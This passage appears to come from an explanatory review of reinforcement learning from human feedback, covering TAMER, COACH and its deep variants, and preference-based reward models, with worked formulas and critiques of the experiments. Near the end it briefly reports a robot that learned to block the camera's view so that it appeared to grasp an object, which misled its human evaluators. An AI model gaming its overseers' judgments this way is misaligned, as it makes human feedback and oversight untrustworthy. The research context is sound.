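| DQN | 200 million | 30 | *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 43 | *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* |
| MR.Q | 10 million | 59 | *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* |
| DreamerV3 | 10 million | 101 | *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* |
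| DreamerV3 | 200 million | 250 | *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* |
| MEME | 200 million | 262 | Kapturowski and colleagues |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 240 | Kapturowski and colleagues |

Simpler agents still do badly. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), which describes an agent designed to train on a desktop computer, reports a best score of 63 after 200 million frames. The strongest agents now play far better than the Deep TAMER agents did, without any human help. Deep TAMER's remaining advantage in this game is learning speed. Its agents had 15 minutes of play, whereas 200 million frames is about 900 hours at the console's normal speed of 60 frames per second.

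### DQN-TAMER: adding the environment's reward

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes both TAMER and Deep TAMER as "reward replacement", because the agent maximises the predicted human score in place of the task's own reward. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, use both. They train one network to predict human scores, as in Deep TAMER, and another to estimate action values from the environment's reward, as in DQN. The networks learn separately, and the agent takes the action that maximises

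α_q Q(s,a) + α_h Ĥ(s,a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01 per cent at every step, so it falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps. This is the action biasing that worked best in Knox and Stone's experiments, but with deep networks instead of simpler models.

Arakawa and colleagues tested DQN-TAMER mostly with synthetic feedback. In the main task, an agent had to navigate a small maze. A program acted as the trainer, giving +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. It measured distance in squares, ignoring walls. To imitate some human failings, they made the program respond up to two steps late, give no feedback some of the time, and, in some runs, stop for good after 30 episodes. A second task, in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, used a similar rule.

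DQN-TAMER did better than either DQN or Deep TAMER alone in both tasks. Deep TAMER did especially badly when feedback was rare, and it stopped improving once the feedback ended, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment. Arakawa and colleagues also tried adding the scores directly to the reward, which helped DQN when feedback was immediate but not when it was delayed.

Synthetic feedback let Arakawa and colleagues average 30 runs per condition, which would be very laborious with people. But the program that generates the feedback applies one fixed rule, and nobody knows how closely human trainers resemble it. The agents also saw coordinates or the neighbouring squares, not images, so these experiments don't test learning from pixels. A real person took part only in a demonstration, in which a toy car learned to get through a maze using the person's facial expressions as feedback.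 A camera system counted a happy face as +1 and an angry, sad, fearful, disgusted or contemptuous one as −1. The researchers report that the car learned well even though the system misread about 15 per cent of the expressions.

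## COACH and Deep COACH: changing the policy directly

TAMER and Deep TAMER predict one score for each action in each state. This suits a trainer who scores a given action in a given state the same way throughout the session. COACH is based on evidence that people's scores also depend on how well the agent has been behaving.

### Training a virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels included scolding and a mild electric shock at the negative end, "Do Nothing" at zero, and praise and treats at the positive end.

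The researchers told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

Each participant then watched three walks from the same starting square. The researchers had programmed every move in advance, so the feedback had no effect on the dog. The first two walks differed between the groups, but on the third walk every dog took the alright route. The scores below are for the first step of the third walk.

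| Condition | First two walks | Third walk | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady | Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, people praised this step if the dog had behaved badly before and criticised it otherwise. The improving group's scores differed significantly from those of each of the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both). If feedback depended only on the action, all three groups should have given the step about the same score.

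Other researchers had already noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but those trainers may just have been getting tired. Fatigue can't explain why one group praised a step that the other groups criticised.

The study is less clear about what people compare the agent's behaviour with. The steady group had the lowest mean score, though it did not differ significantly from the degrading group's. If people had been scoring the advantage, the steady group should have given about zero, because the dog's behaviour never changed, and the degrading group should have given the lowest scores. The steady group had seen a better route in the examples and may have judged the dog partly against that. Not everyone in the improving group responded to the improvement, either. Half of them gave 24 or more, but the group's mean was only 9.8, so the other half must have averaged below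 zero. The experiment is good evidence that the agent's past behaviour can change the sign of a score, but much weaker evidence that the score equals the advantage.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, still cites this small study for the claim that trainers tend to reward improvement relative to the learner's current competence. Newer data are harder to interpret. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examines the scores that 50 people gave in real time to agents playing three games, and reports that nearly identical stretches of behaviour received very different scores at different moments. The paper treats this as inconsistency. Lapses of attention would produce this pattern, but so would policy-dependent feedback if the agent's performance had changed between those moments.

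### Why the advantage fits

Suppose an agent has three actions in some state, with action values of 0, 5 and 10, and already behaves perfectly everywhere else. The state value V is the average of these values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. An action's advantage is its value minus V.

| What the policy does in this state | V | Advantage of the action worth 0 | Advantage of the action worth 5 | Advantage of the action worth 10 |
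|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action worth 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Always takes the action worth 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always takes the action worth 10 | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action is always worth 5, but it gets praise (+5) when the agent usually does worse and criticism (−5) when the agent usually does better, like the detour in the dog study. A TAMER model makes only one prediction for this action, so a trainer who scores this way gives it contradictory labels. After one of each, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.

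MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback is useful as well as natural. They describe three strategies from behaviour analysis, a field of psychology that studies how reinforcement changes behaviour, and show that the advantage is consistent with all three.

With *diminishing returns*, the trainer gradually gives less praise for a good action as the agent adopts it. Suppose the agent takes the best action with probability p and otherwise takes the worst. V is then 10p, so the advantage of the best action is 10(1 − p), which is 5 when p is 0.5, 1 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 1. The trainer has less to do as the agent improves, and doesn't have to announce that training is over.

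*Differential feedback* means giving larger scores for larger changes. If an agent always takes the worst of three actions, switching to the best one deserves twice as much praise as switching to the middle one. The agent can learn from the size of the score which changes matter most.

In *policy shaping*, the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is still an improvement and criticises it once the agent can do better. This is useful if the agent has so many possible behaviours that it is unlikely to come across the best one by chance, because the trainer can still point it in the right direction. (An unrelated algorithm is also called Policy Shaping.)

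A trainer can't calculate the advantage exactly because they can't see the agent's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues assume that people estimate the policy by watching what the agent does.

### The COACH update

COACH is a modified *actor-critic* algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of the state value V. After each step, an ordinary critic computes the *temporal-difference error*,

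r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which measures how much better the step turned out than expected. If the estimate of V is accurate, this error equals the advantage on average, and the actor uses it in the policy-gradient formula. COACH removes the learned critic and uses the trainer's score f in its place:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions and stores one number for each, called the action's *preference*. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its preference. If the preferences differ by 1, the action with the higher preference has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.731.

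The agent takes this action and the trainer gives +1. The gradient ∇ log π is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269 for the preference of the action taken and −0.269 for the other. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first preference rises by 0.134 and the second falls by the same amount. The gap between them grows from 1 to 1.269, and the probability of the favoured action rises from 0.731 to 0.781. A second +1 raises it by less, to 0.816.

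If the agent instead takes the less likely action and the trainer gives −1, the direction is 0.731 for that action's preference and −0.731 for the other. The negative feedback reverses both signs, so the gap grows to 1.731 and the favoured action's probability rises to 0.850. Criticising an unlikely action therefore changes the policy more than praising a likely one.

If the trainer gives no score, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change, so a trainer can stop praising a behaviour without weakening it. TAMER treats silence as missing data, but under COACH's assumption it is also a correct score for an action that is no better or worse than usual.

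MacGlashan and colleagues base their convergence argument on an existing theorem about policy gradients. If the average score for each action equals Q(s,a) minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state, the updates on average increase the agent's total discounted reward. The policy then approaches a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. The advantage meets this condition because it is Q(s,a) minus V(s). Individual scores can be noisy as long as their average is right. The guarantee doesn't cover trainers whose scores depart from this pattern, as those of the steady group in the dog study seem to have done. However, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant, E-COACH, also converges under other kinds of feedback.

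### Delay and eligibility traces

The basic update assumes that each score refers to the action the agent has just taken. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, MacGlashan and colleagues wrote a version called Real-time COACH, which matches each score with what the agent was doing a fixed number of steps, d, earlier. For the TurtleBot they set d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds.

A score may also be about more than one step. COACH therefore keeps an *eligibility trace*, e, a running total of the directions ∇ log π for past actions, in which older actions count for less. At every step the program multiplies the whole trace by λ, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the direction for the action from d steps ago:

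e ← λe + ∇ log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α f e

With λ = 0.95, the weight of an action halves about every 13.5 steps, or 0.45 seconds. In the earlier example, the TurtleBot turned for 12 steps and then drove forward for 6 before the delay began. TAMER's uniform distribution gives turning two thirds of the credit. COACH's eligibility trace weights recent steps more heavily, so turning gets 56 per cent of the weight for those 18 steps and driving forward gets 44 per cent.

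The trainer can choose between several traces with different values of λ. On the TurtleBot, the +1 and −1 buttons used a trace with λ = 0.95, and the +4 button used one with λ = 0.9999, in which an action's weight takes almost four minutes to halve. Each training session lasted less than two minutes, so pressing +4 reinforced nearly everything the robot had done in the session.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested traces in a simulated grid world. When the program acting as trainer gave a positive score only at the goal, COACH learned poorly with λ = 0, because the score was never credited to earlier steps. With λ = 0.9 it learned to behave reasonably, though more slowly than Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

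### Five behaviours on a robot

The TurtleBot experiment used a pink ball that the trainer could move and a fixed cylinder with an orange top. The robot could drive forwards or backwards, rotate in either direction, or do nothing. The researchers designed the robot's image features by hand to show roughly where each colour appeared and how close it was. The trainer, who couldn't see these features, gave scores with a Nintendo Wii controller.

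| Behaviour | What the robot should do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | Learned | Failed |
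| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

COACH used the same settings for all five behaviours and learned each one in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking that it worked.

The trainer taught the first three behaviours directly and the other two by combining simpler behaviours. For the alternate task, the robot first learned to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, and then learned to do the same with the cylinder. When the trainer put out both objects, the COACH robot went back and forth between them. The TAMER robot forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and drifted off course.

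For cylinder navigation, the trainer used *lure training*, a technique from animal training. After the robot had learned to follow a ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then pressed +4. The long trace reinforced the whole approach: turning towards the cylinder, driving to it and stopping. Afterwards the robot could do this without the ball. TAMER failed because it spread each score over only 0.6 seconds of behaviour. That failure is mostly a credit assignment problem, and is little evidence about whether feedback is an advantage. A longer window might have helped, as it did for Deep TAMER in Bowling.

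This is more a demonstration than a controlled comparison. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who used diminishing returns and differential feedback with both algorithms. Because COACH assumes such feedback and TAMER doesn't, a trainer who kept scoring good actions consistently might have got better results from TAMER.

The TurtleBot version of COACH also changed the action preferences directly instead of following the policy gradient, because this made the robot respond faster. In the two-action example, a score of +1 would add the full 0.5 to the favoured action's preference and raise its probability to 0.818, compared with 0.781 under the gradient update. MacGlashan and colleagues' convergence argument is about the policy gradient, so it doesn't strictly apply to this version.

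### Deep COACH: learning from images

Arumugam and colleagues developed Deep COACH, which adapts COACH to Minecraft, where the agent receives colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH uses a frozen encoder that reduces each image to 100 features. The researchers trained the encoder beforehand on 10,000 images from an agent that acted at random. A small network, with at most 30 units in each layer, turns the features into a probability for each action. Only this network learns from the trainer's scores of +1 or −1.

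Deep COACH also has a replay buffer. Each entry is a *window* of up to 10 consecutive steps that ends with the step the trainer scored. At every time step, the program draws 16 windows at random, computes an eligibility trace for each, multiplies it by that window's score, and updates the policy with the average. The traces use λ = 0.35, so the scored step has about 65 per cent of the weight in a full window and the step before it about 23 per cent. Over a run of 500 steps, the program draws about 8,000 windows, so with fewer than 100 scores in the buffer, it would use each one more than 80 times on average.

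Replay causes a problem for a policy gradient, which assumes that the actions come from the current policy. The stored ones come from older versions of it. Deep COACH therefore records how probable each action was when the agent took it, and multiplies that step's contribution by an *importance ratio*:

π(a|s) under the current policy / π(a|s) at the time

An action whose probability has risen from 0.4 to 0.6 counts 1.5 times as much, and one whose probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1 counts a quarter as much.

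The ratio corrects for changes in how often the agent takes an action, but not for changes in what the score means. Suppose the trainer praised the action worth 5 when the agent usually took the one worth 0. Once the agent has improved, the same action deserves criticism, but the buffer still contains the old praise and the program keeps training on it. Deep COACH treats old scores as still valid, although COACH is based on the idea that a trainer's scores change as the agent improves.

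Deep COACH also keeps the action probabilities close together by adding a bonus for *entropy*. The entropy of a policy is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the top action's preference is about 4.6 higher than the others', so many scores are needed to change the agent's choice. With 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the gap to the second action is about 0.09, and a few scores can change it. Arumugam and colleagues wanted trainers to see quickly that their feedback had an effect, because otherwise they might become frustrated and give up. The bonus also reduces the influence of occasional wrong scores.

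### Why greedy choice breaks the theory

If the agent drew its actions from such similar probabilities, it would behave almost randomly, and the trainer would have no clear behaviour to judge. Deep COACH therefore always takes the most probable action, which is called *greedy* selection. Arumugam and colleagues call this consistent with COACH, but the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues published draws its actions at random from the policy's probabilities.

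Greedy selection breaks an assumption of the policy-gradient theory, as Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge. One result is an incorrect importance ratio. If the agent takes an action to which the policy gives a probability of 0.36, the program records 0.36, even though greedy selection made that action certain. If the action's probability later rises to 0.45, the program uses a ratio of 0.45 / 0.36 = 1.25, when the correct ratio is 0.45 / 1 = 0.45. The agent was also certain not to take any other action, and no ratio can make up for the missing data on those actions.

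The trainer's estimate of the policy is wrong too. Someone who watches a greedy agent take the best action every time will conclude that it has learned the task and stop praising it, but the policy that the program is updating may still be nearly uniform. With three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, a nearly uniform policy has a value V of about 5, so the best action still has an advantage of about +5.

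Arumugam and colleagues accept this because they think it matters more that people can follow what the agent is doing. They argue that the update still reflects the general way the policy should change. That may be true in practice, but COACH's convergence argument doesn't apply to Deep COACH. Like a TAMER agent, a greedy agent tries a new action only when an update changes the ranking of its actions.

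### Two tasks in Minecraft

Arumugam and colleagues compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER and the original COACH on two tasks. All three used a pretrained encoder, but the original COACH had a linear policy on top of it instead of a network. The agent could move forward or rotate left or right.

In goal navigation, the agent started at a random place in a room of 10 by 10 squares and had up to 200 steps to reach a gold block in the centre. In perimeter patrol, it had to walk clockwise round the edge of the same room for 500 steps. No simple reward measures success at patrolling, so the researchers recorded the agent's distance from the centre and its angle around it. A patrolling agent's distance should stay about the same while its angle changes in a regular cycle.

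| Task | Trials | Deep COACH | Deep TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal navigation | 5 | Reached the goal consistently after a few episodes | Reached the goal consistently after a few episodes | Sometimes reached the goal but did not generalise |
| Perimeter patrol | 3 | Walked round the room in a regular cycle, with a few lapses | Went round more slowly and often stopped | No regular pattern |

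Deep COACH learned each task from fewer than 100 scores, in 10 to 15 minutes. Its trainers gave mostly negative scores at first and needed only a few positive ones. Deep TAMER needed many more scores before its behaviour visibly changed. While patrolling, it sometimes got stuck alternating between left and right turns. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to its credit assignment, in which successive scores covered overlapping stretches of time and so credited opposite turns.

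The original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating a single action, and no amount of feedback could change it. Arumugam and colleagues suspect this happened because it mapped a large input directly to a few actions. The policy gradient also makes such a policy hard to change. In the two-action example, if the favoured action has a probability of 0.999, the preference gap is about 6.9, and a score of −1 reduces it by only 0.001. Deep COACH's entropy bonus keeps the probabilities from becoming so extreme. But Deep COACH also adds a nonlinear network and a replay buffer, so we can't tell from this comparison which change made the difference.

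The results show that Deep COACH can learn from images with very little feedback, at least from trainers who know it well. Both trainers were authors on the paper. They did a warm-up run before each trial that counted, and chose the settings after what they call prolonged but informal tuning. They leave training by non-experts to future work. Deep TAMER did as well as Deep COACH at reaching the gold block, so the evidence that Deep COACH performs better comes from three trials of the patrol task.

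Arumugam and colleagues also present the decline in feedback during training as a sign that feedback depends on the policy. But most of the scores were criticisms, and a trainer has less to criticise when the agent makes fewer mistakes. Feedback would decline in the same way if the trainer gave each wrong action the same score throughout training and stayed silent about correct ones.

The Deep COACH paper is inconsistent about timing. It gives the length of one step as just over a second, but the agent's rate as four actions per second. The first figure fits better with a few hundred steps in 10 to 15 minutes.

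### Another method called COACH

An unrelated method is also called COACH, short for "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans". Its version for neural networks, D-COACH, is easy to confuse with Deep COACH. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*. The teacher indicates the direction in which the agent's action should change, instead of scoring the action. This requires continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel.

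Suppose a car sets its steering to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the teacher presses the left arrow. If the correction size is 0.1, the program subtracts that from 0.2 and trains the policy, by regression, to output 0.1 in that state. The teacher supplies a target action, as in imitation learning, but the target is an improvement and not necessarily the best action.

Pérez-Dattari and colleagues asked ten people to train agents this way in two driving tasks, in 20-minute sessions. Their improved version trains the encoder during the session, so the teacher doesn't have to record demonstrations first. This saved about 45 per cent of the teacher's time in one task and more than 80 per cent in the other. These results are about corrections, so they are not evidence for or against COACH's assumption that a score is an advantage.

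### Comparisons by other researchers

The groups that developed the new algorithms also ran the TurtleBot and Minecraft comparisons. Arumugam and colleagues proposed a user study of Deep COACH and Deep TAMER with non-expert trainers and several tasks, which would also measure how much feedback people gave and how satisfied they were. No independent group appears to have published such a study since 2019.

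Some later researchers have deliberately avoided comparing TAMER with COACH. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) extends TAMER but does not test it against COACH, on the grounds that the two make different assumptions about feedback and suit different kinds of it. A fair comparison is difficult because giving every trainer the same instructions will probably favour one algorithm, while giving them different instructions changes the feedback.

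Other studies that might have included COACH tested only the TAMER family. *Learning from Human Feedback* (Kircher, 2019) combined versions of TAMER with advice, in which the person suggests an action, and tested the combinations with simulated and real users. In most experiments with real users, advice worked better than scores.

Sheidlower, Short and Moore (2022) observe in *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that TAMER and COACH have succeeded mainly in tasks with a small set of discrete actions, whereas many robots need continuous ones. Their algorithm, CAIR, learns one policy from a teacher's scores and another from the environment's reward, and combines them. They compared CAIR with DQN-TAMER but not with COACH.

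Sheidlower and colleagues tested CAIR with programs that followed simple rules as teachers. One approved whenever a simulated walker moved forward at a visible speed with one leg off the ground and had not fallen. CAIR learned quickly at first, but some ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms eventually overtook it. They suspect this happened because the program kept approving of almost everything once the agent could walk, whereas a human teacher would have adapted. Feedback from a fixed rule doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so these experiments can't test COACH's assumption that human feedback does.

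## Reward models learned from comparisons of clips

TAMER and COACH need a person to score the agent while it acts. In Christiano and colleagues' preference-based method, the person compares recorded clips instead, and the agent trains on a reward model fitted to those comparisons.

Before 2017, researchers had mostly tried learning from comparisons on small tasks with hand-designed features. Some had asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour, which Christiano and colleagues estimate would take about ten times as much human time per answer as comparing clips. In 2017, they made the idea work with deep networks on tasks that need millions of agent steps.

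### Three processes at once

The program maintains a policy π and a preference-based reward model r̂, both of them neural networks. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in the environment. The program uses r̂ to predict a reward for each step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward.
2. The program takes pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person for comparison.
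3. The program refits r̂ to the answers collected so far, and the first process starts using the new version.

The agent doesn't wait for the person. It keeps practising with the current r̂ while the person decides.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle train the policy, but r̂ keeps changing, so behaviour that earned a high predicted reward early in training may earn a low one later. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because these had worked with changing rewards before. For Atari games they used an actor-critic algorithm of the kind that COACH modifies, but kept the learned critic. For simulated robots they used trust region policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Both algorithms take distant rewards into account. With the Atari discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value.

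The person can choose the left clip or the right clip, call it a tie, or answer "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards "can't tell" answers. Paid contractors did most of the labelling on the standard tasks. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clips. For a hopping robot, "better" meant moving to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Before labelling an Atari game, the contractors played it for five minutes.

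The two clips almost never start from the same situation, so one may show an agent that is already in trouble. Contractors were told to ignore how an agent reached its starting situation and to give no credit, for example, for having reached a more advanced level.

### From choices to a reward function

To learn from the choices, the program needs a rule that converts predicted rewards into the probability of each answer. Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards r̂ over all the steps in clip 1, and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

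P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and P₂ = 1 − P₁. Elo ratings in chess are similar, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

The program then adjusts r̂ to make the actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one answer is

loss = −μ₁ log P₁ − μ₂ log P₂

If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are one half.

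Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3.2 for clip 1 and 2.2 for clip 2. The model then predicts that the person will choose clip 1 with probability P₁ = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if they choose clip 1 and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if they choose clip 2. The update raises the sum for the chosen clip and lowers the sum for the other. A surprising choice changes the model more, because the strength of the update is the probability the model gave to the other clip, which is 0.269 if the person chooses clip 1 and 0.731 if they choose clip 2.

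Within a clip, the loss has the same gradient with respect to each step's predicted reward. If a person prefers a clip in which a robot stumbles and then makes a perfect jump, the update pushes up the predicted reward for both the stumble and the jump. The model can learn to tell them apart only from other comparisons, such as one in which a clip with a stumble loses. TAMER has a similar problem when it spreads a score over recent actions, but it also has to estimate the trainer's reaction time, whereas in a clip comparison it is clear exactly which steps the person was judging.

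People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Under the basic formula, if the sums differ by 10, the wrong answer has a probability of about 0.00005 and a loss of 10. One slip could then change the model a lot. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 per cent of answers are random, which gives

P₁′ = 0.9 P₁ + 0.05

In the example, the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.708, and the loss for choosing clip 1 rises from 0.313 to 0.345. No answer can now have a probability below 0.05, so the loss can't exceed 3.0, and a mistaken answer on an obvious pair has almost no effect. But a correct answer also has little effect when the model is confidently wrong.

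### Normalising the reward

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes this kind of training as logistic regression on reward differences. If the clips are equally long, adding 5 to r̂ for every possible step raises both sums by the same amount and doesn't change the loss. The labels therefore can't determine the overall level of r̂.

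Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation. They chose 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, where the smaller value let them keep the settings that work with the game's real reward.

The overall level of the reward would matter in a task that can end early, because an agent that earned a positive reward at every step would try to prolong the episode, and one that earned a negative reward at every step would try to end it. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings, though their reason was that an ending can reveal something about the task. For instance, the standard version of a robot task stopped when the robot fell over. They replaced this ending with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the agent had to learn about from the labels. In the Atari games, they also covered the score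 with a black rectangle to keep it out of the network's input.

### Choosing which clips to compare

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement. The program also holds back about 37 per cent of the answers from each network to check for overfitting. It normalises each network's predicted rewards separately and uses the average of the three normalised predictions as r̂.

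The ensemble also helps to choose which pairs of clips the person compares. For every pair it shows, the program draws about ten candidate pairs from the agent's latest behaviour. Each network predicts the person's choice, and the program selects the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

| Probability that clip 1 wins, according to the three networks | Variance | Likely to be shown? |
|---|---|---|
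| 0.90, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.082 | Yes |
| 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.002 | No |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | No |

In the last row, all three networks agree that the clips are equally good, so none can predict the answer. The clips may really be equally good, in which case the answer would add little information, or the networks may all have failed to learn the same difference between them. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and say that the program would ideally estimate how much useful information each answer would provide. Zhang and colleagues describe later methods that try to do this.

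### Asking less often over time

People need to compare many clips early in training, because an untrained r̂ would give the agent meaningless rewards. They also need to compare clips later, because the agent reaches new situations as it improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, the agent sometimes learned bizarre behaviour.

They therefore spread the labels over the run at a declining rate. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels came from a policy that had not yet learned anything. After T further steps, the labelling rate was proportional to

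2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it halved after 2 million steps and was down to a quarter after 6 million. For Atari, the program collected 500 labels before training began, and the rate then halved after 5 million frames. With human labellers the schedule was only approximate, because contractors worked at uneven speeds.

In the Atari experiments, r̂ was trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels still had an effect late in the run. Its input was four consecutive screen images, without the agent's action. Unlike Deep TAMER and Deep COACH, it had no pretrained encoder, so all of its layers were trained on the preference labels.

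### Eight simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks. In most, a robot with a particular kind of body had to move to the right. Others included balancing a pendulum and reaching for a target. As in similar tests, they hid the true reward from the agent. They removed the usual penalty for using too much force, because a viewer can't see force in a video.

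For each task, a person answered 700 queries. For comparison, the researchers trained agents directly on the true reward. They also ran the method with *synthetic labels*, which came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though their progress was less steady. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that r̂ may have been easier to learn from because it gives some reward to behaviour that usually leads to success. They also mention other possible explanations, such as a difference in the scale of the rewards.

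Human labels clearly beat synthetic ones on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. The instructions were to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a useful intermediate goal. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective. The improvement therefore came partly from the better instructions people had written for the labelers.

There is less evidence from human labellers than from synthetic labels. Each synthetic result is an average of five runs, but each task had only one run with human labels. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, labelled two of the eight tasks.

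### Seven Atari games

The Atari experiments used seven games and 5,500 human queries per game. Christiano and colleagues again compared human labels with synthetic ones and with training on the game's real reward.

| Game | Synthetic labels compared with the real reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never equal, but the agent improved substantially |
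| Enduro | Difficult to learn with either |

In most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. They often did about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. People make mistakes, and several contractors with different standards sometimes labelled the same run. Contractors also worked in bursts, so many of their labels could come from a short stretch of training when the agent's behaviour varied little.

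In Qbert, the player jumps around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. With human labels, the agent never learned to complete the first level. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of this game may be confusing. The results with synthetic labels support this explanation. A program produced those labels directly from the rewards, without having to interpret the clips, and the agent trained on them eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning.

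In the driving game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that acts at random rarely does this, so it rarely sees any reward to learn from. Both the ordinary reinforcement learner and the agent trained on synthetic labels struggled for this reason. Human labellers also favoured clips in which the car was only getting closer to overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed the ordinary reinforcement learner. It only scored about the same as DQN, so its success partly reflects a weak baseline.

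In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) summarise the same experiments in stronger terms, calling the Enduro result superhuman and reporting that the method "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout. The original paper is milder about Breakout, where agents with synthetic labels reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

### Backflips and other new behaviours

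The method's real purpose is to teach behaviour for which nobody has a reward function. Christiano and colleagues tried three examples:

| Behaviour | Human queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper robot does backflips | 900 | Flips, lands upright and repeats consistently |
| Half-Cheetah robot moves forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of labelling |
| Car in Enduro stays level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stays level much of the time, but changes of background confuse it |

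OpenAI also wrote a reward function for the backflip by hand. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on the robot's height and movement. Writing it took two hours, more than twice as long as the labelling, and the resulting flip looked less elegant. This compares only one attempt at each method, and the researchers gave the 900 answers themselves. They had no true reward to measure the three behaviours against, so they could only judge them by watching.

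People can also misjudge what a clip shows. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. This looked like a successful grasp, so people preferred those clips, and the reward model correctly learned their mistaken preference. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

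### Testing the clips and the queries

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. One test replaced comparisons with numerical scores, which is relevant to the broader question of which kind of feedback makes better training data.

In another test, on the robot tasks only, the researchers shortened each clip to a single step. The agents did much worse with the same number of labels, and the researchers estimate that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. A program made the comparisons, so human confusion can't explain the difference. The agents did worse because a label about one step contains less information than a label about 15 to 60 steps.

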